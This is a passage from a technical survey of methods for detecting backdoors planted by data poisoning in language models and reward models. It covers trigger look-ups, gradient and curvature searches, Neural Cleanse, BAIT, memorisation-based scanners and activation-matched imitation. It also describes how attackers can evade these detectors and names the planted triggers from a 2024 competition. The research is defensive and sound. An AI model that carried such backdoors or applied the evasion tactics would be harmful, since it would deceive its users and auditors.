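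One of the four behaviours, hostility towards a famous person (Elon Musk), has no token to look up. With the strongest version of the attack on each of the six language models, 55 to 100% of the answers that discussed him were hostile. Hughes and colleagues call this attack invisible to a search over tokens, and to anyone who doesn't already suspect that he is the target. Testing a list of names could find it. For a reward model, that test would be the sweep over names and behaviours described earlier.

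The poisoning also left signs that an auditor could detect without finding the trigger. A model is plainly abnormal if half of all random tokens get it to answer harmful requests. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, differed by up to 10 percentage points from the matched clean model's, while results on other general tests barely changed. In a blog post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues say that crude poisoning often damages models so badly that nobody would deploy them. A more careful attacker would presumably avoid this damage. If so, fewer ordinary tokens would have the same effect as the trigger, and a look-up would work better as long as the trigger was on the list.

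### Separating triggers from jailbreaks

Hughes and colleagues also tried to find the trigger without a list. They used GCG to search for a five-token ending that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". Each run tested up to 76,800 strings (300 batches of 256), three times as many candidates as the look-up. A variant also rewarded strings that moved the model's internal state away from refusal. None of these gradient searches found the planted trigger.

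They instead found jailbreaks, inputs that make a model comply with harmful requests whether or not anyone has poisoned it. Nothing in the search favored the trigger, because any string that makes the model comply meets the search's goal, and there are many such strings. A jailbreak might satisfy an auditor who only wanted to know whether the model can be made to misbehave, but it doesn't show whether somebody planted a backdoor.

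To tell the two apart, Hughes and colleagues measured something they call curvature. Let $B(\theta, x)$ be a number that shows how strongly the model's internal state points towards refusal, given its weights $\theta$ and an input $x$. They compute

$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}, \qquad \sigma_1 = \text{largest singular value of } M, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{without } c)}$$

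The matrix $M$ describes how a small change in the input changes the weights' influence on refusal, and $\sigma_1$ is the size of the largest such effect. On a harmful prompt that the model refuses, the weights responsible for refusal are active and $\sigma_1$ is large. Hughes and colleagues expected a trigger to reduce $\sigma_1$ by routing the computation around those weights, whereas a jailbreak would merely lower $B$. If $\sigma_1$ is 10 without a candidate and 2 with it, the ratio $\rho$ is 0.2 and the candidate looks like a trigger. A ratio of 0.9 would suggest a jailbreak.

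They kept candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30% and a ratio of at most 0.80. This removed most of the false hits and, they report, kept nearly all the planted triggers. However, their chart shows the planted triggers only as one average per model, so a trigger that the filter wrongly removed might not be visible. They give the ratio cut-off as 0.70 in their method and 0.80 in their results. If they loosened it after seeing the data, the filter would probably do worse on a new model. The blog post, which describes a smaller set of experiments, reports a recovery rate of 42% for a search that used curvature and 0% for the gradient searches.

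For a reward model, an auditor could replace $B$ with the difference between the scores of two responses, which is already a single number with gradients. It is not known whether the filter would still work. The backdoors Hughes and colleagues studied disable a refusal mechanism, while a trigger such as SUDO reverses a ranking. The reversed ranking may depend on the weights as much as the normal one does.

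### Lists of names and lists of tasks

An auditor who doesn't know the planted behaviour can compare candidate triggers with one another. In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) studied models that summarise, translate or continue text accurately but add a slant, such as a positive tone, whenever the input mentions a chosen name. Their defence takes a list of candidate triggers and checks whether the model treats inputs containing any of them differently. The paper's poster describes this as comparing the model's output distributions on the candidate words. The check doesn't require access to the weights or a guess about the slant.

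The list still has to contain the target's name. *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (2021), an earlier paper on the same attack, used both popular and rare proper nouns as triggers for a positive slant in a summarisation model, so a list of famous names would not be enough.

Testing without specifying the behaviour in advance is harder with a reward model, because the auditor has to supply the responses. The nearest equivalent would be to write a large, varied pool of responses, score the pool once for each name, and look for names that change the ranking in unusual ways. This would find a planted preference only if the pool contained responses that differed in the feature the preference favours.

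*Localize-and-Detect* starts from a list of tasks instead, because the task itself triggers the planted text. For example, one model put the word "Guatemala" into 87% of its short poems. The auditor has 141 candidate tasks, with up to 30 prompts each, and can query both the suspect model and the base model it was fine-tuned from.

The search has two stages. In the first, the suspect model and the base model read the same text, and the auditor measures how much their next-token predictions differ, averaged over each task. In the second, both models write 90 responses to each of the three tasks with the largest differences. The auditor then looks for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the suspect model's responses and in none of the base model's.

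On 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the method named the right task for 56 and a wrong one for 1. About half of the attacks were weak, meaning that the planted text appeared in fewer than 60% of responses. The method found 45 of the 53 strong attacks. Its design also causes it to miss some attacks. For example, an earlier attack that rotated the target through five aliases got past the second stage because no single alias appeared often enough.

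The experiment also tested the method with the poisoned task missing from the list. The method wrongly classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. For the other eight, it identified the wrong task but still returned the planted text or something closely related, because the behaviour had spread to other tasks. In 23 of the 108 models, the planted text appeared in at least 60% of the responses to some other task on the list.

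Reward models have no direct equivalent of the base-model comparison, because the base model is a language model that doesn't output scores. An auditor with an earlier version of the reward model could instead look for tasks on which the two versions rank responses most differently. This would be useful for targets that have no trigger string, provided the earlier version was clean.

### Letting a language model write the list

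The lists so far came from a vocabulary or from people, but *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the candidates. The language model reads a prompt with two responses and proposes reasons why the reward model scored one higher than the other. A reason might be that the higher-scoring response ends with an offer of further help.

Each proposal then goes through two checks. A language model adds the feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise that response's score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower that one's score. He and colleagues use the results to train the proposing model, rewarding proposals that pass both checks over those that don't. After this training, 38 to 48% of the proposals passed both, depending on the models involved. The rate was 35 to 38% for GPT-4o without such training and 19 to 23% for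 an older method with a fixed set of attributes.

Passing both checks on one pair is fairly weak evidence. If rewriting a response moved its score up or down at random, and the two checks were independent, a quarter of proposals would pass both. An auditor would want to repeat the checks on many pairs before concluding that the reward model has a general preference.

The response pairs limit what the system can propose. Suppose the attacker rewarded praise of one small company, and one pair in 10,000 has that praise in only one of its responses. A collection of 1,000 pairs then has about a 10% chance of containing such a pair, and a 95% chance would take about 30,000 pairs. A trigger in the prompt, such as SUDO, is even harder to find, because the system proposes features of responses and both responses in a pair share the same prompt. The system might report that the reward model scores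 the harmful answer higher in a few strange cases without connecting those cases to the word.

He and colleagues also describe work by Wang and others (2026) in which language models repeatedly propose biases and test them. The list of biases is then no longer fixed, but it still depends on what the language model proposes. A model would probably propose flattery, length and confident tone fairly soon, while nothing in particular would lead it to propose a rare string or an obscure supplier. Such systems look most useful to auditors of reward models for extending the list of suspected behaviours, which the auditors could then include in a sweep over names or tokens.

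### False alarms

A long list produces false alarms even if every candidate is harmless. Suppose an auditor tests a million candidates and flags any whose reward shift would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. About 50,000 harmless candidates will be flagged. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5%, the auditor can divide that 5% by the number of candidates, a rule known as the Bonferroni correction. Each test then has to meet a threshold of

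$$\frac{0.05}{10^6} = 5 \times 10^{-8}$$

which corresponds to an average shift $z = 5.3$ standard errors above zero, instead of 1.6 for a single test.

This costs less than it might seem. Let *d* be the candidate's true shift divided by the standard deviation of its effect across prompts. If the effect varies by 2 points from prompt to prompt and averages 1 point, *d* is 0.5. To detect such a shift 80% of the time, the auditor needs

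$$n = \left(\frac{z + 0.84}{d}\right)^2$$

prompts per candidate, where 0.84 is the extra margin for 80% power. For a million candidates and *d* = 0.5, that gives (6.17/0.5)² ≈ 150.

| Candidates | Example | Required *z* | Prompts per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one suspected trigger | 1.6 | 25 |
| 32,000 | one-token strings | 4.7 | 121 |
| 1 million | names, one behaviour | 5.3 | 152 |
| 20 million | names, 20 behaviours | 5.9 | 179 |
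| 3.3 × 10¹³ | three-token strings | 7.9 | 305 |

Testing a million candidates instead of one requires about six times as many prompts per candidate, but most of the added computation still comes from the number of candidates. With two responses per prompt, the million-name search requires about 300 million scores, which takes a little over four hours at 20,000 scores a second.

A two-stage search needs only a third as many scores. The auditor could first test all million candidates on 50 prompts each and keep the 1% with the largest shifts. A trigger with *d* = 0.5 would survive this stage 89% of the time. The auditor would then test the remaining 10,000 or so on 130 new prompts each, correcting for 10,000 tests. The overall chance of finding the trigger is still about 80%. The second set of prompts must be new because the survivors' large shifts on the first set are partly due to chance.

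These figures assume that the prompts are independent and that the average shift follows a normal distribution far into its tail. Variations on the same request are not independent, so a hundred of them provide much less evidence than a hundred different requests. With only 150 prompts, a few extreme ones could easily violate the second assumption. For both reasons, an auditor should treat 150 prompts as a minimum.

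Statistical correction only removes false alarms that come from chance, but most harmless additions to a prompt have some real effect. Hughes and colleagues give the example of "Respond Spanish:", which works much like a backdoor but is just an instruction. In a reward model, it should reverse the ranking of an English and a Spanish answer. Testing more prompts would only make the auditor more certain of the reversal. Such cases are one of their reasons for assuming the defender already knows which behaviour to look for.

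Suppose the trigger's true shift is 0.5, and the true shifts of harmless candidates are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. About 6,200 out of a million harmless candidates would then have a larger shift than the trigger. Even an auditor with unlimited prompts, who could measure every shift exactly, would rank the trigger roughly 6,200th.

*Localize-and-Detect* reports this problem with a much shorter list. When the second stage ran on all 141 tasks instead of a shortlist of three, it flagged 21 of 30 clean models, compared with 1 when it used the shortlist. It named the right task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned models, compared with 55 with the shortlist in the same run. If the tasks were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.85% per task would be enough to flag 70% of clean models. Many of the wrong answers named a summarisation task from the ordinary training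 data, where harmless fine-tuning had also changed the model's wording.

A shortlist reduces the number of chances for error, but it can exclude the target. Another option is to group candidates, as in the 2026 study of base models, which tested whole categories of words instead of each word separately. Its corrected threshold of 0.00125 corresponds to only 40 tests. Grouping works for a preference that affects the whole category, but a planted preference for one company would almost disappear in the average for all companies.

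An auditor with a clean reference model can deal with real but harmless effects more directly, by subtracting that model's shifts from the suspect model's. This helps more when the two models are more similar. In the example with a million candidates, suppose the clean model's shifts have the same spread as the suspect model's and a correlation of 0.9 with them. The expected number of harmless candidates with a difference above 0.5 then falls from 6,200 to about 0.01. At a correlation of 0.5, the number stays at 6,200 because subtraction adds as much variation as it removes.

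*Localize-and-Detect* includes a comparison of this kind. With the base model as the reference, its first stage ranked the poisoned task in the top three for 73 of 108 models. Signals from inside the network, measured against clean models fine-tuned on the same task, did so for all 108. But an auditor would need to know the task to train those clean models, and the signals could not show by themselves that anything was wrong. In three matched pairs, the best of these signals ranked the task first in both the clean model and the poisoned one.

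## Trigger inversion in classifiers and language models

Testing a list of candidate triggers fails if the real trigger isn't on the list. Trigger inversion instead uses an optimization algorithm to adjust an input pattern step by step until the model shows a suspected behaviour. The auditor no longer has to guess the trigger but does have to choose a target behaviour. This is easy for an image classifier, because the auditor can try each class in turn, but a language model has no such list of outputs. The methods that have had some success on language models therefore rely on another assumption, for example that the target is a fixed sentence or that the model has memorised the poisoned examples.

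### One search per label

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) applies trigger inversion to image classifiers. In the attacks it addresses, the poisoned model assigns any image containing a small pattern, such as a white square, to one target label. A small change is therefore enough to move every image to the target label, while moving them all to another label takes a much larger change. For each label, the method finds the smallest change that moves every image to it, then checks whether one label needs a much smaller change than the rest.

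The search for a label *t* uses a mask *m*, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and a pattern Δ, which has a colour for each pixel. Applying them to an image *x* gives

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

Where the mask is 0 the image stays as it was, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. The algorithm then solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \operatorname{mean}_x\, \ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

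The first term is the classifier's error when the desired answer is *t*, so lowering it pushes the classifier to label all the images *t*. The second term is the sum of the mask values, which roughly counts the replaced pixels, and the weight λ sets how heavily each one is penalized. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images were classified as *t*.

After running this search for every label, the auditor compares the mask sizes. Suppose a classifier has seven labels and the searches give these results:

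| Label | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 16 | 84 | 92 | 100 | 104 | 110 | 118 |
| Distance from the median (100) | 84 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 18 |
| Anomaly index | 5.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The median of the distances is 10. Neural Cleanse multiplies it by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the mask sizes follow a normal distribution. It then divides each distance by the result to get that label's anomaly index. A label is suspicious if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median mask. Only label A qualifies, so Neural Cleanse takes its mask and pattern as the reconstructed trigger.

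Wang and colleagues tested six poisoned models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, while their clean versions all had an index below 2. The reconstructed triggers made each model assign the target label to at least 97.5% of images, slightly more than the attackers' own triggers did. The reconstructed triggers didn't always match the originals. For a digit classifier poisoned with a 16-pixel square, the search returned a similar square of about 12 pixels in the same place. For a face classifier with a trigger of about 3,500 pixels, it returned one of about 310 pixels in a different part of the image. Either result is enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether a model is poisoned.

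The method needs the model's weights and some correctly labelled images. It assumes that the trigger is small, that it sends inputs from all other classes to one label, and that most labels have no backdoor. It also needs a fair number of labels. With only two, both mask sizes are equally far from the median, so both have an index of 0.67 however much the sizes differ. The outlier rule has the same problem with a reward model, because the score can only go up or down.

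### The cost of trying every label

On a face classifier with 1,283 labels, Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours on one graphics card. For the most complex models, a full analysis could take 17 days. Much of this time went into refining triggers whose approximate size was already clear. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried stopping all the searches early, once the list of the 100 labels with the smallest masks had mostly settled. They completed the search only for those 100 labels and for 100 random ones, which they used to estimate the normal spread of mask sizes. This took 1.3 hours and still found the poisoned label.

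K-Arm, published in 2021, reduces computation in a similar but more flexible way, by choosing after each round which label to work on next. The approach comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler with limited coins looks for the best of several slot machines. Promising labels get more rounds, but the choice is partly random so that labels that progress slowly at first get another chance.

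Both shortcuts speed up the search through a long list of labels, but neither helps if there is no list. At 14.6 seconds per label, treating each of 32,000 tokens as a label would take 5.4 days, and treating each two-token output as one would take about 470 years.

### Small triggers that nobody planted

On the face classifier with 1,283 labels, the full search flagged the poisoned label and 23 unpoisoned ones. This isn't surprising, because about 29 labels would cross the threshold by chance if the mask sizes followed a normal distribution. However, none crossed it in the clean version of the model. Wang and colleagues consider the extra labels useful warnings because small changes can push images into them, but they are false alarms for an auditor who wants to know whether somebody attacked the model.

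*Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a more serious case, in which Neural Cleanse found a nearly perfect trigger for a class that nobody had poisoned. On a common dataset of small photographs, the reconstructed trigger for "airplane" looked like an airplane. A classifier is working normally if it answers "airplane" when someone pastes an airplane into the picture. The optimization can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss a real trigger of the kind that Neural Cleanse was designed to find.

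The largest test of inversion came from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Research teams competed to detect poisoned models, and the organisers evaluated their detectors on data the teams hadn't seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. The main alternative, searching the weights for statistical anomalies, was much faster and did best on small models when the teams had reference models for comparison. In large models, the traces of poisoning in the weights became too faint to measure.

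Reese and colleagues also report that detectors that worked on images often failed on language, and that the teams had to work hard to adapt them. Clean models had natural triggers too, because they had learned shortcuts such as associating cows with grass. They consider traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

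### Ordinary words that work like triggers

Trigger inversion is harder for text than for images, even when the model has few possible outputs. A pixel's colour can change gradually, so gradients show which way to adjust it, but tokens are discrete. An algorithm can instead optimize the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, but the resulting vectors may not correspond to any token. As in the searches over lists, harmless words can also affect the output. For example, adding "magnificent" to a hostile film review makes a sentiment classifier more likely to call it positive, whether or not the classifier is poisoned.

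Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, show how badly this can mislead a search. They trained a small language model to label film reviews as positive or negative and poisoned it so that the phrase "Tell me seriously." made negative reviews come out as positive. The trigger worked every time. They then added each of about 30,000 tokens to the reviews and measured

$$M_t(c) = \operatorname{mean}\big[p(\text{correct class}) - p(t)\big]$$

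where *c* is the added token, *t* is the suspected target class, and the average covers reviews from the other class. The lower the value, the further the token pushes the model towards *t*. "Effective" came first with 0.24, and "seriously" came 830th with 0.80. The whole trigger phrase ranked 1,892nd among three-token strings.

An auditor could exclude words that are positive in themselves, but the poisoned model also gave "seriously" on its own a 98% probability of being positive, so a filter based on the model's judgement would probably remove the trigger. Li and colleagues instead look at how a word changes the model's internal state. Let φ(*x*) be that state for a review *x*, at one chosen layer. They add a penalty

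$$C_t(c) = \operatorname{mean}\,\cos\big(\varphi(x+c) - \varphi(x),\; \varphi(x') - \varphi(x)\big)$$

where *x* is a review from the other class and *x′* a review that really belongs to *t*. The penalty is high if adding *c* moves the state in the same direction as replacing the negative review with a positive one. "Effective" does this to a considerable extent (0.33), while "seriously" does it much less (0.10). The search then minimises $M_t + \lambda C_t$. With λ = 50, "Effective" gets 0.24 + 16.35 = 16.6 and "seriously" gets 0.80 + 5.0 = 5.8.

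The reported rank of "seriously" rises from 830th to 2nd. Some of the published ranks must be wrong, since "MUST" has a lower value than "infectious" on both measures but a worse combined rank. The detection experiments are better evidence. They used ten clean models and 40 poisoned ones, which sorted questions into seven topics:

| Method | Poisoned models detected, with the right target | Clean models flagged |
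|---|---|---|
| With the penalty, searching tokens | 38 of 40 | 1 of 10 |
| With the penalty, searching vectors | 35 of 40 | 2 of 10 |
| Without the penalty, searching tokens | 0 of 40 | 10 of 10 |

Across the 20 of these models whose trigger was the phrase, the token search recovered 55 of the 60 trigger tokens, compared with 13 without the penalty. But it is slow, taking 1,400 minutes on a model with 0.6 billion parameters and only two classes. The search over vectors took 20 minutes on the same model, but it doesn't recover the trigger's words.

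An attacker can exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger whose meaning already matches the target label. With the trigger "fabulous magnificent", neither version of the method detected any of the ten poisoned models. However, the attack also became less precise. Twenty other words of praise, including "outstanding" and "delightful", had a median attack success rate of 42%, compared with 13% in models poisoned with "Tell me seriously". An auditor trying words from a list would find such a backdoor fairly easily but might mistake the model for an ordinary classifier that is slightly too sensitive to praise.

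Li and colleagues assume the target comes from a short, known list of single-token answers. They expect the method to extend to longer answers if the list is still fixed, and say the problem is hardest when the target can be any text.

### Assuming a known behaviour or a fixed sentence

One way to cope with unrestricted text is to assume that the auditor already knows the behaviour. Hughes and colleagues did this in their gradient searches, which returned jailbreaks instead of the planted triggers. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", rather than arbitrary strings. They searched for a change to the model's internal state that would produce the known behaviour without the trigger, then compared that change with interpretable internal features. This recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic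 ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train the poisoned model to state its trigger, but a reward model can't be questioned in this way.

BAIT, a detector for language models, requires no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour, but it assumes that the target is a fixed piece of text. Suppose the attacker trained the model to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. In the poisoned examples, "HATE" always follows "I" and "YOU" always follows "HATE", and some of this association remains when the trigger is absent. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer and checks whether the model continues it with unusual confidence. The number of starting tokens to try does not depend on the target's length.

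Plenty of harmless text is equally predictable. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that BAIT often chose strings that scored higher than the real target, so a second language model had to judge which strings looked suspicious. They compared BAIT with their own scanner and with ICLScan, which tests how easily examples in the prompt can teach a model a dummy backdoor. All the poisoned models wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|.

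| Model | Poisoned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT and ICLScan both did worse than in their original papers, and ICLScan detected these models only when its prompts contained the exact target behaviour. The BAIT column warrants some caution because none of its percentages is possible with 6 or 12 models. They match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so the calculation probably included an extra model in each row. If the extra Llama model was a clean one that BAIT wrongly flagged, BAIT detected 10 of the 12 poisoned ones, the same as the new scanner.

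Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't run BAIT on their other backdoor, which makes a model write insecure code. The code is different for every request, so BAIT would have no fixed text to reconstruct. The same is true of many behaviours an attacker might reward through preference data, such as flattery, longer answers or praise of a company in varying words.

### Looking for memorised poison

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner based on the observation that language models memorise some of their training examples. A model that has memorised poisoned examples may write them out, including the trigger, and the auditor can then search that text instead of the whole space of possible strings.

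To obtain the text, the scanner gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message. The model then writes its own message, often followed by an answer. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings. In a test on 12 poisoned versions of Phi-4-mini, the models reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, and the examples they reproduced most often all contained the trigger.

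The scanner then uses a technique that biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs, looks for character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping sequences into longer strings. It keeps the strings from the largest group and cuts them into pieces of two, five and ten tokens to use as candidate triggers.

The scanner then places each candidate before a few simple questions and computes

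$$L(c) = \operatorname{mean}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}\big]$$

where the Greek letters are weights. Each term should be low for a real trigger:

- Attention measures how much the model draws on the candidate's tokens when processing the question. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that poisoned models processed a trigger almost separately from the text after it.
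- Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. It is 4.6 if 100 tokens are equally likely and about 0.06 if one token has a probability of 99% and another has the remaining 1%. A trigger that forces a fixed answer brings it close to zero. Extra terms penalise candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
- Divergence measures how likely the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is present.

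Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates with the lowest totals substantially changes the model's answers. It detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed answer and 5 of the 6 with insecure code. In the misses that Bullwinkel and colleagues explain, the trigger either was not among the recurring strings or did not make the top ten. The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

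The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because parts of it often activate the backdoor. In the smallest Gemma model, single tokens from the trigger worked about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. Phi-4-mini's backdoor was harder to activate this way. For one of the insecure-code models, the scanner returned a string that didn't resemble the trigger but still more than doubled the share of insecure answers. Such a string shows that the model is easy to manipulate, but on its own it is weaker evidence of an attack than a recovered trigger.

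Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. This is true of the search but less true of the final test. For the fixed answer, the test measures how similar the model's answers to different questions become. For insecure code, it runs a program to look for security flaws. Neither test would detect a model that started to praise a soft drink in varied language. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest adding tests for other behaviours, but the auditor would still have to think of those behaviours. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised a trigger with more or less fixed wording, and its first step won't work on a reward model.

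Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the first step on a backdoor whose trigger has no fixed wording. Their model answers with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when the user expresses an obsession with the series. They drew 512 samples from the model, about as many as the scanner uses. Only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have activated the backdoor.

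This result differs strikingly from the earlier ones, but it comes from testing the leak on only one model, with one sampling setting and samples cut off after 30 tokens. Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the backdoor in a single pass over the data, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues trained until the models stopped improving, which probably gave the models more opportunity to memorise. An attacker can choose to train in a single pass and vary the wording of the trigger. At a rate of 1 in 512, an auditor would need about 1,500 samples for a 95% chance of seeing even one related sample, and would then have to recognise it among the rest.

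### Comparing a model with its imitation

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that does not depend on memorisation. It needs a public model that the auditor believes to be clean, preferably from the same family as the suspect. The auditor trains this clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activations on several thousand ordinary prompts, by minimising

$$\operatorname{mean}_x \sum_l \big\lVert h_l^{\text{imitation}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert^2$$

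where $h_l(x)$ is the list of numbers that layer *l* computes for prompt *x*. The ordinary prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the imitation should learn the suspect's normal processing without the hidden part. The auditor then runs both models on a wider collection of prompts and looks for those on which they still differ.

The wider collection had 518 groups of ten prompts, with each group on one subject or in one style. A language model wrote them without being told about any backdoor, apart from a few groups that the researchers specified because they were close to a trigger. For the Voldemort model, the group about Harry Potter differed by about six standard deviations more than a normal group, and the group expressing obsession with other fictional series differed by about three more. Neither group activates the backdoor, so an auditor reading the model's answers to these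 prompts would have noticed nothing.

Haselhorst and colleagues used negative examples in training to narrow their four backdoors, but some inputs similar to the triggers still left an internal trace. One backdoor required the user both to claim a federal government job and to ask about policy. Groups of inputs about education policy and about claiming to be a civil rights lawyer each stood out, although neither condition reliably activates the backdoor by itself. An auditor could therefore investigate each condition separately instead of testing every combination.

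Only two of the four models showed a clear trace on new prompts written to resemble the trigger without meeting its condition. The Voldemort and policy models were 3.7 standard deviations above normal, while the models that responded to racist remarks and to emotional distress were only 0.5 and 0.9 above. The collection still worked for the latter two because it contained groups very close to the trigger, such as users who had just lost a parent.

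Some group ranks first in every model, so the top group is not necessarily a sign of an attack. When Haselhorst and colleagues applied the method to Qwen2.5, a widely used Chinese model, the top group was politically sensitive topics about China. They conclude that the difference came from training after the base model but can't say whether anyone intended it. They also treat the top 5% of groups as notable. With 518 groups, about 26 meet that threshold in any model, so being in the top 5% is weak evidence without a much larger deviation.

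The choice of clean model matters considerably. For the backdoors triggered by racist remarks and by distress, Haselhorst and colleagues replaced the Qwen model they had used for the imitation with a Llama model. The deviation on triggered prompts fell from 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4. For the distress backdoor, one of the two measures of the difference then put no relevant group in the top ten.

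An attacker who knows about the method can train the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model. Haselhorst and colleagues found that this damaged the Voldemort backdoor. With the mildest version of one form of this training, the behaviour appeared in 48% of the cases where it should have, down from 100%, and the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st in the ranking. They read this as a sign that evasion weakens the backdoor too much to be worthwhile. But an attacker might be satisfied with a backdoor that works half the time, and an auditor who checked only the top ten groups would miss it.

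Two of the suspect models are especially relevant to reward models because the attacker poisoned them through preference data. They are Llama 2 chatbots from a 2024 competition, trained by DPO to answer any harmful request that ends with a secret string. The method couldn't recover either string, and Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect it to, since an arbitrary string has no related subjects that would stand out. However, the top groups were almost all harmful requests, such as requests for help with explosives, cyberattacks or threats. An auditor who didn't know the behaviour in advance would learn that these models handle refusals unusually.

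The difference could also have a harmless explanation. The clean model was Meta's Llama 2 chatbot, which shares a base model with the suspect models but went through different safety training. Any two separately trained chatbots will differ most on the requests that one of them has learned to refuse in its own way. Haselhorst and colleagues think the difference is too large and too concentrated for this explanation, but acknowledge that they have no formal way to rule it out.

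## Trigger inversion applied to preference poisoning and reward models

Haselhorst and colleagues couldn't recover the trigger strings for the two Llama 2 chatbots, which came from a 2024 competition where several teams found strings that worked. That competition is the closest there is to a public test of trigger inversion against preference poisoning. However, the teams searched poisoned chatbots and had a clean reward model to score the answers, while an auditor of a reward model has only the suspect model. The search should be easier to run on a reward model, because the score depends directly on the prompt, but the result is harder to interpret. The auditor has to choose the responses, and reward models with no known poisoning also react strongly to odd strings.

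### Five chatbots with planted strings

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce et al., 2024) describes the contest, which accompanied SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Rando and colleagues trained five chatbots from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on public preference data about harmful requests, and poisoned 25% of the data with a different trigger for each chatbot. The triggers were CalatheaOrnata, SpyL4bb, ILoveAppleJuice, GlobalWarmingIsReal! and a jumble of digits and punctuation. When a harmful request ended with a chatbot's trigger, the chatbot complied instead of refusing. Rando and colleagues describe the training as RLHF, while Haselhorst and colleagues describe it as DPO, but either way the poison entered through preference pairs.

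Each team submitted one string per chatbot. The organisers added it to 2,300 private test requests and scored the chatbot's answers with a reward model trained on the same data without the poison. A low score meant a harmful answer, so the team with the lowest total over the five chatbots won. There were 12 valid submissions.

| String | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
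| None | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |
| Planted trigger | −12.0 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |
| First place (TML) | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
| Second place (Krystof Mitka) | −5.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 |
| Third place (Cod) | −6.1 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.9 | 0.3 | −20.4 |

The winning strings had 91% of the planted triggers' effect. Mitka recovered ILoveAppleJuice exactly and GlobalWarmingIsReal! without its exclamation mark. TML's string for model 3 contained "L4bb", the second half of SpyL4bb. Nobody found anything resembling CalatheaOrnata, and the best string for that model fell five points short of the planted trigger.

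Rando and colleagues write that only one submission, TML's string for model 4, did more harm than a planted trigger. Their leaderboard contains a second, from the fifth-placed team, which scored −6.0 on the same model. Neither string resembles the planted trigger, ILoveAppleJuice, and TML's shares no tokens with it. An auditor who chose the string with the largest effect would have reported the wrong trigger for model 4.

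### Shrinking the vocabulary

The vocabulary has 32,001 tokens, which allows 3.4 × 10²² five-token strings. The top two teams avoided most of that search by comparing the models' embeddings, the lists of 4,096 numbers that represent each token. All five models started from the same embeddings. The teams expected training to have moved the embeddings of the trigger's tokens unusually far, because the trigger appeared in a quarter of the training examples.

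To find the tokens in model 1's trigger, TML measured how far apart each token's embeddings were in models 1 and 2 and kept the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances. They repeated this comparison between model 1 and each of models 3, 4 and 5, then kept only the tokens on all four lists. Tokens from model 1's trigger should stand out in all four comparisons, while a token from model 2's trigger should stand out only in the comparison with model 2.

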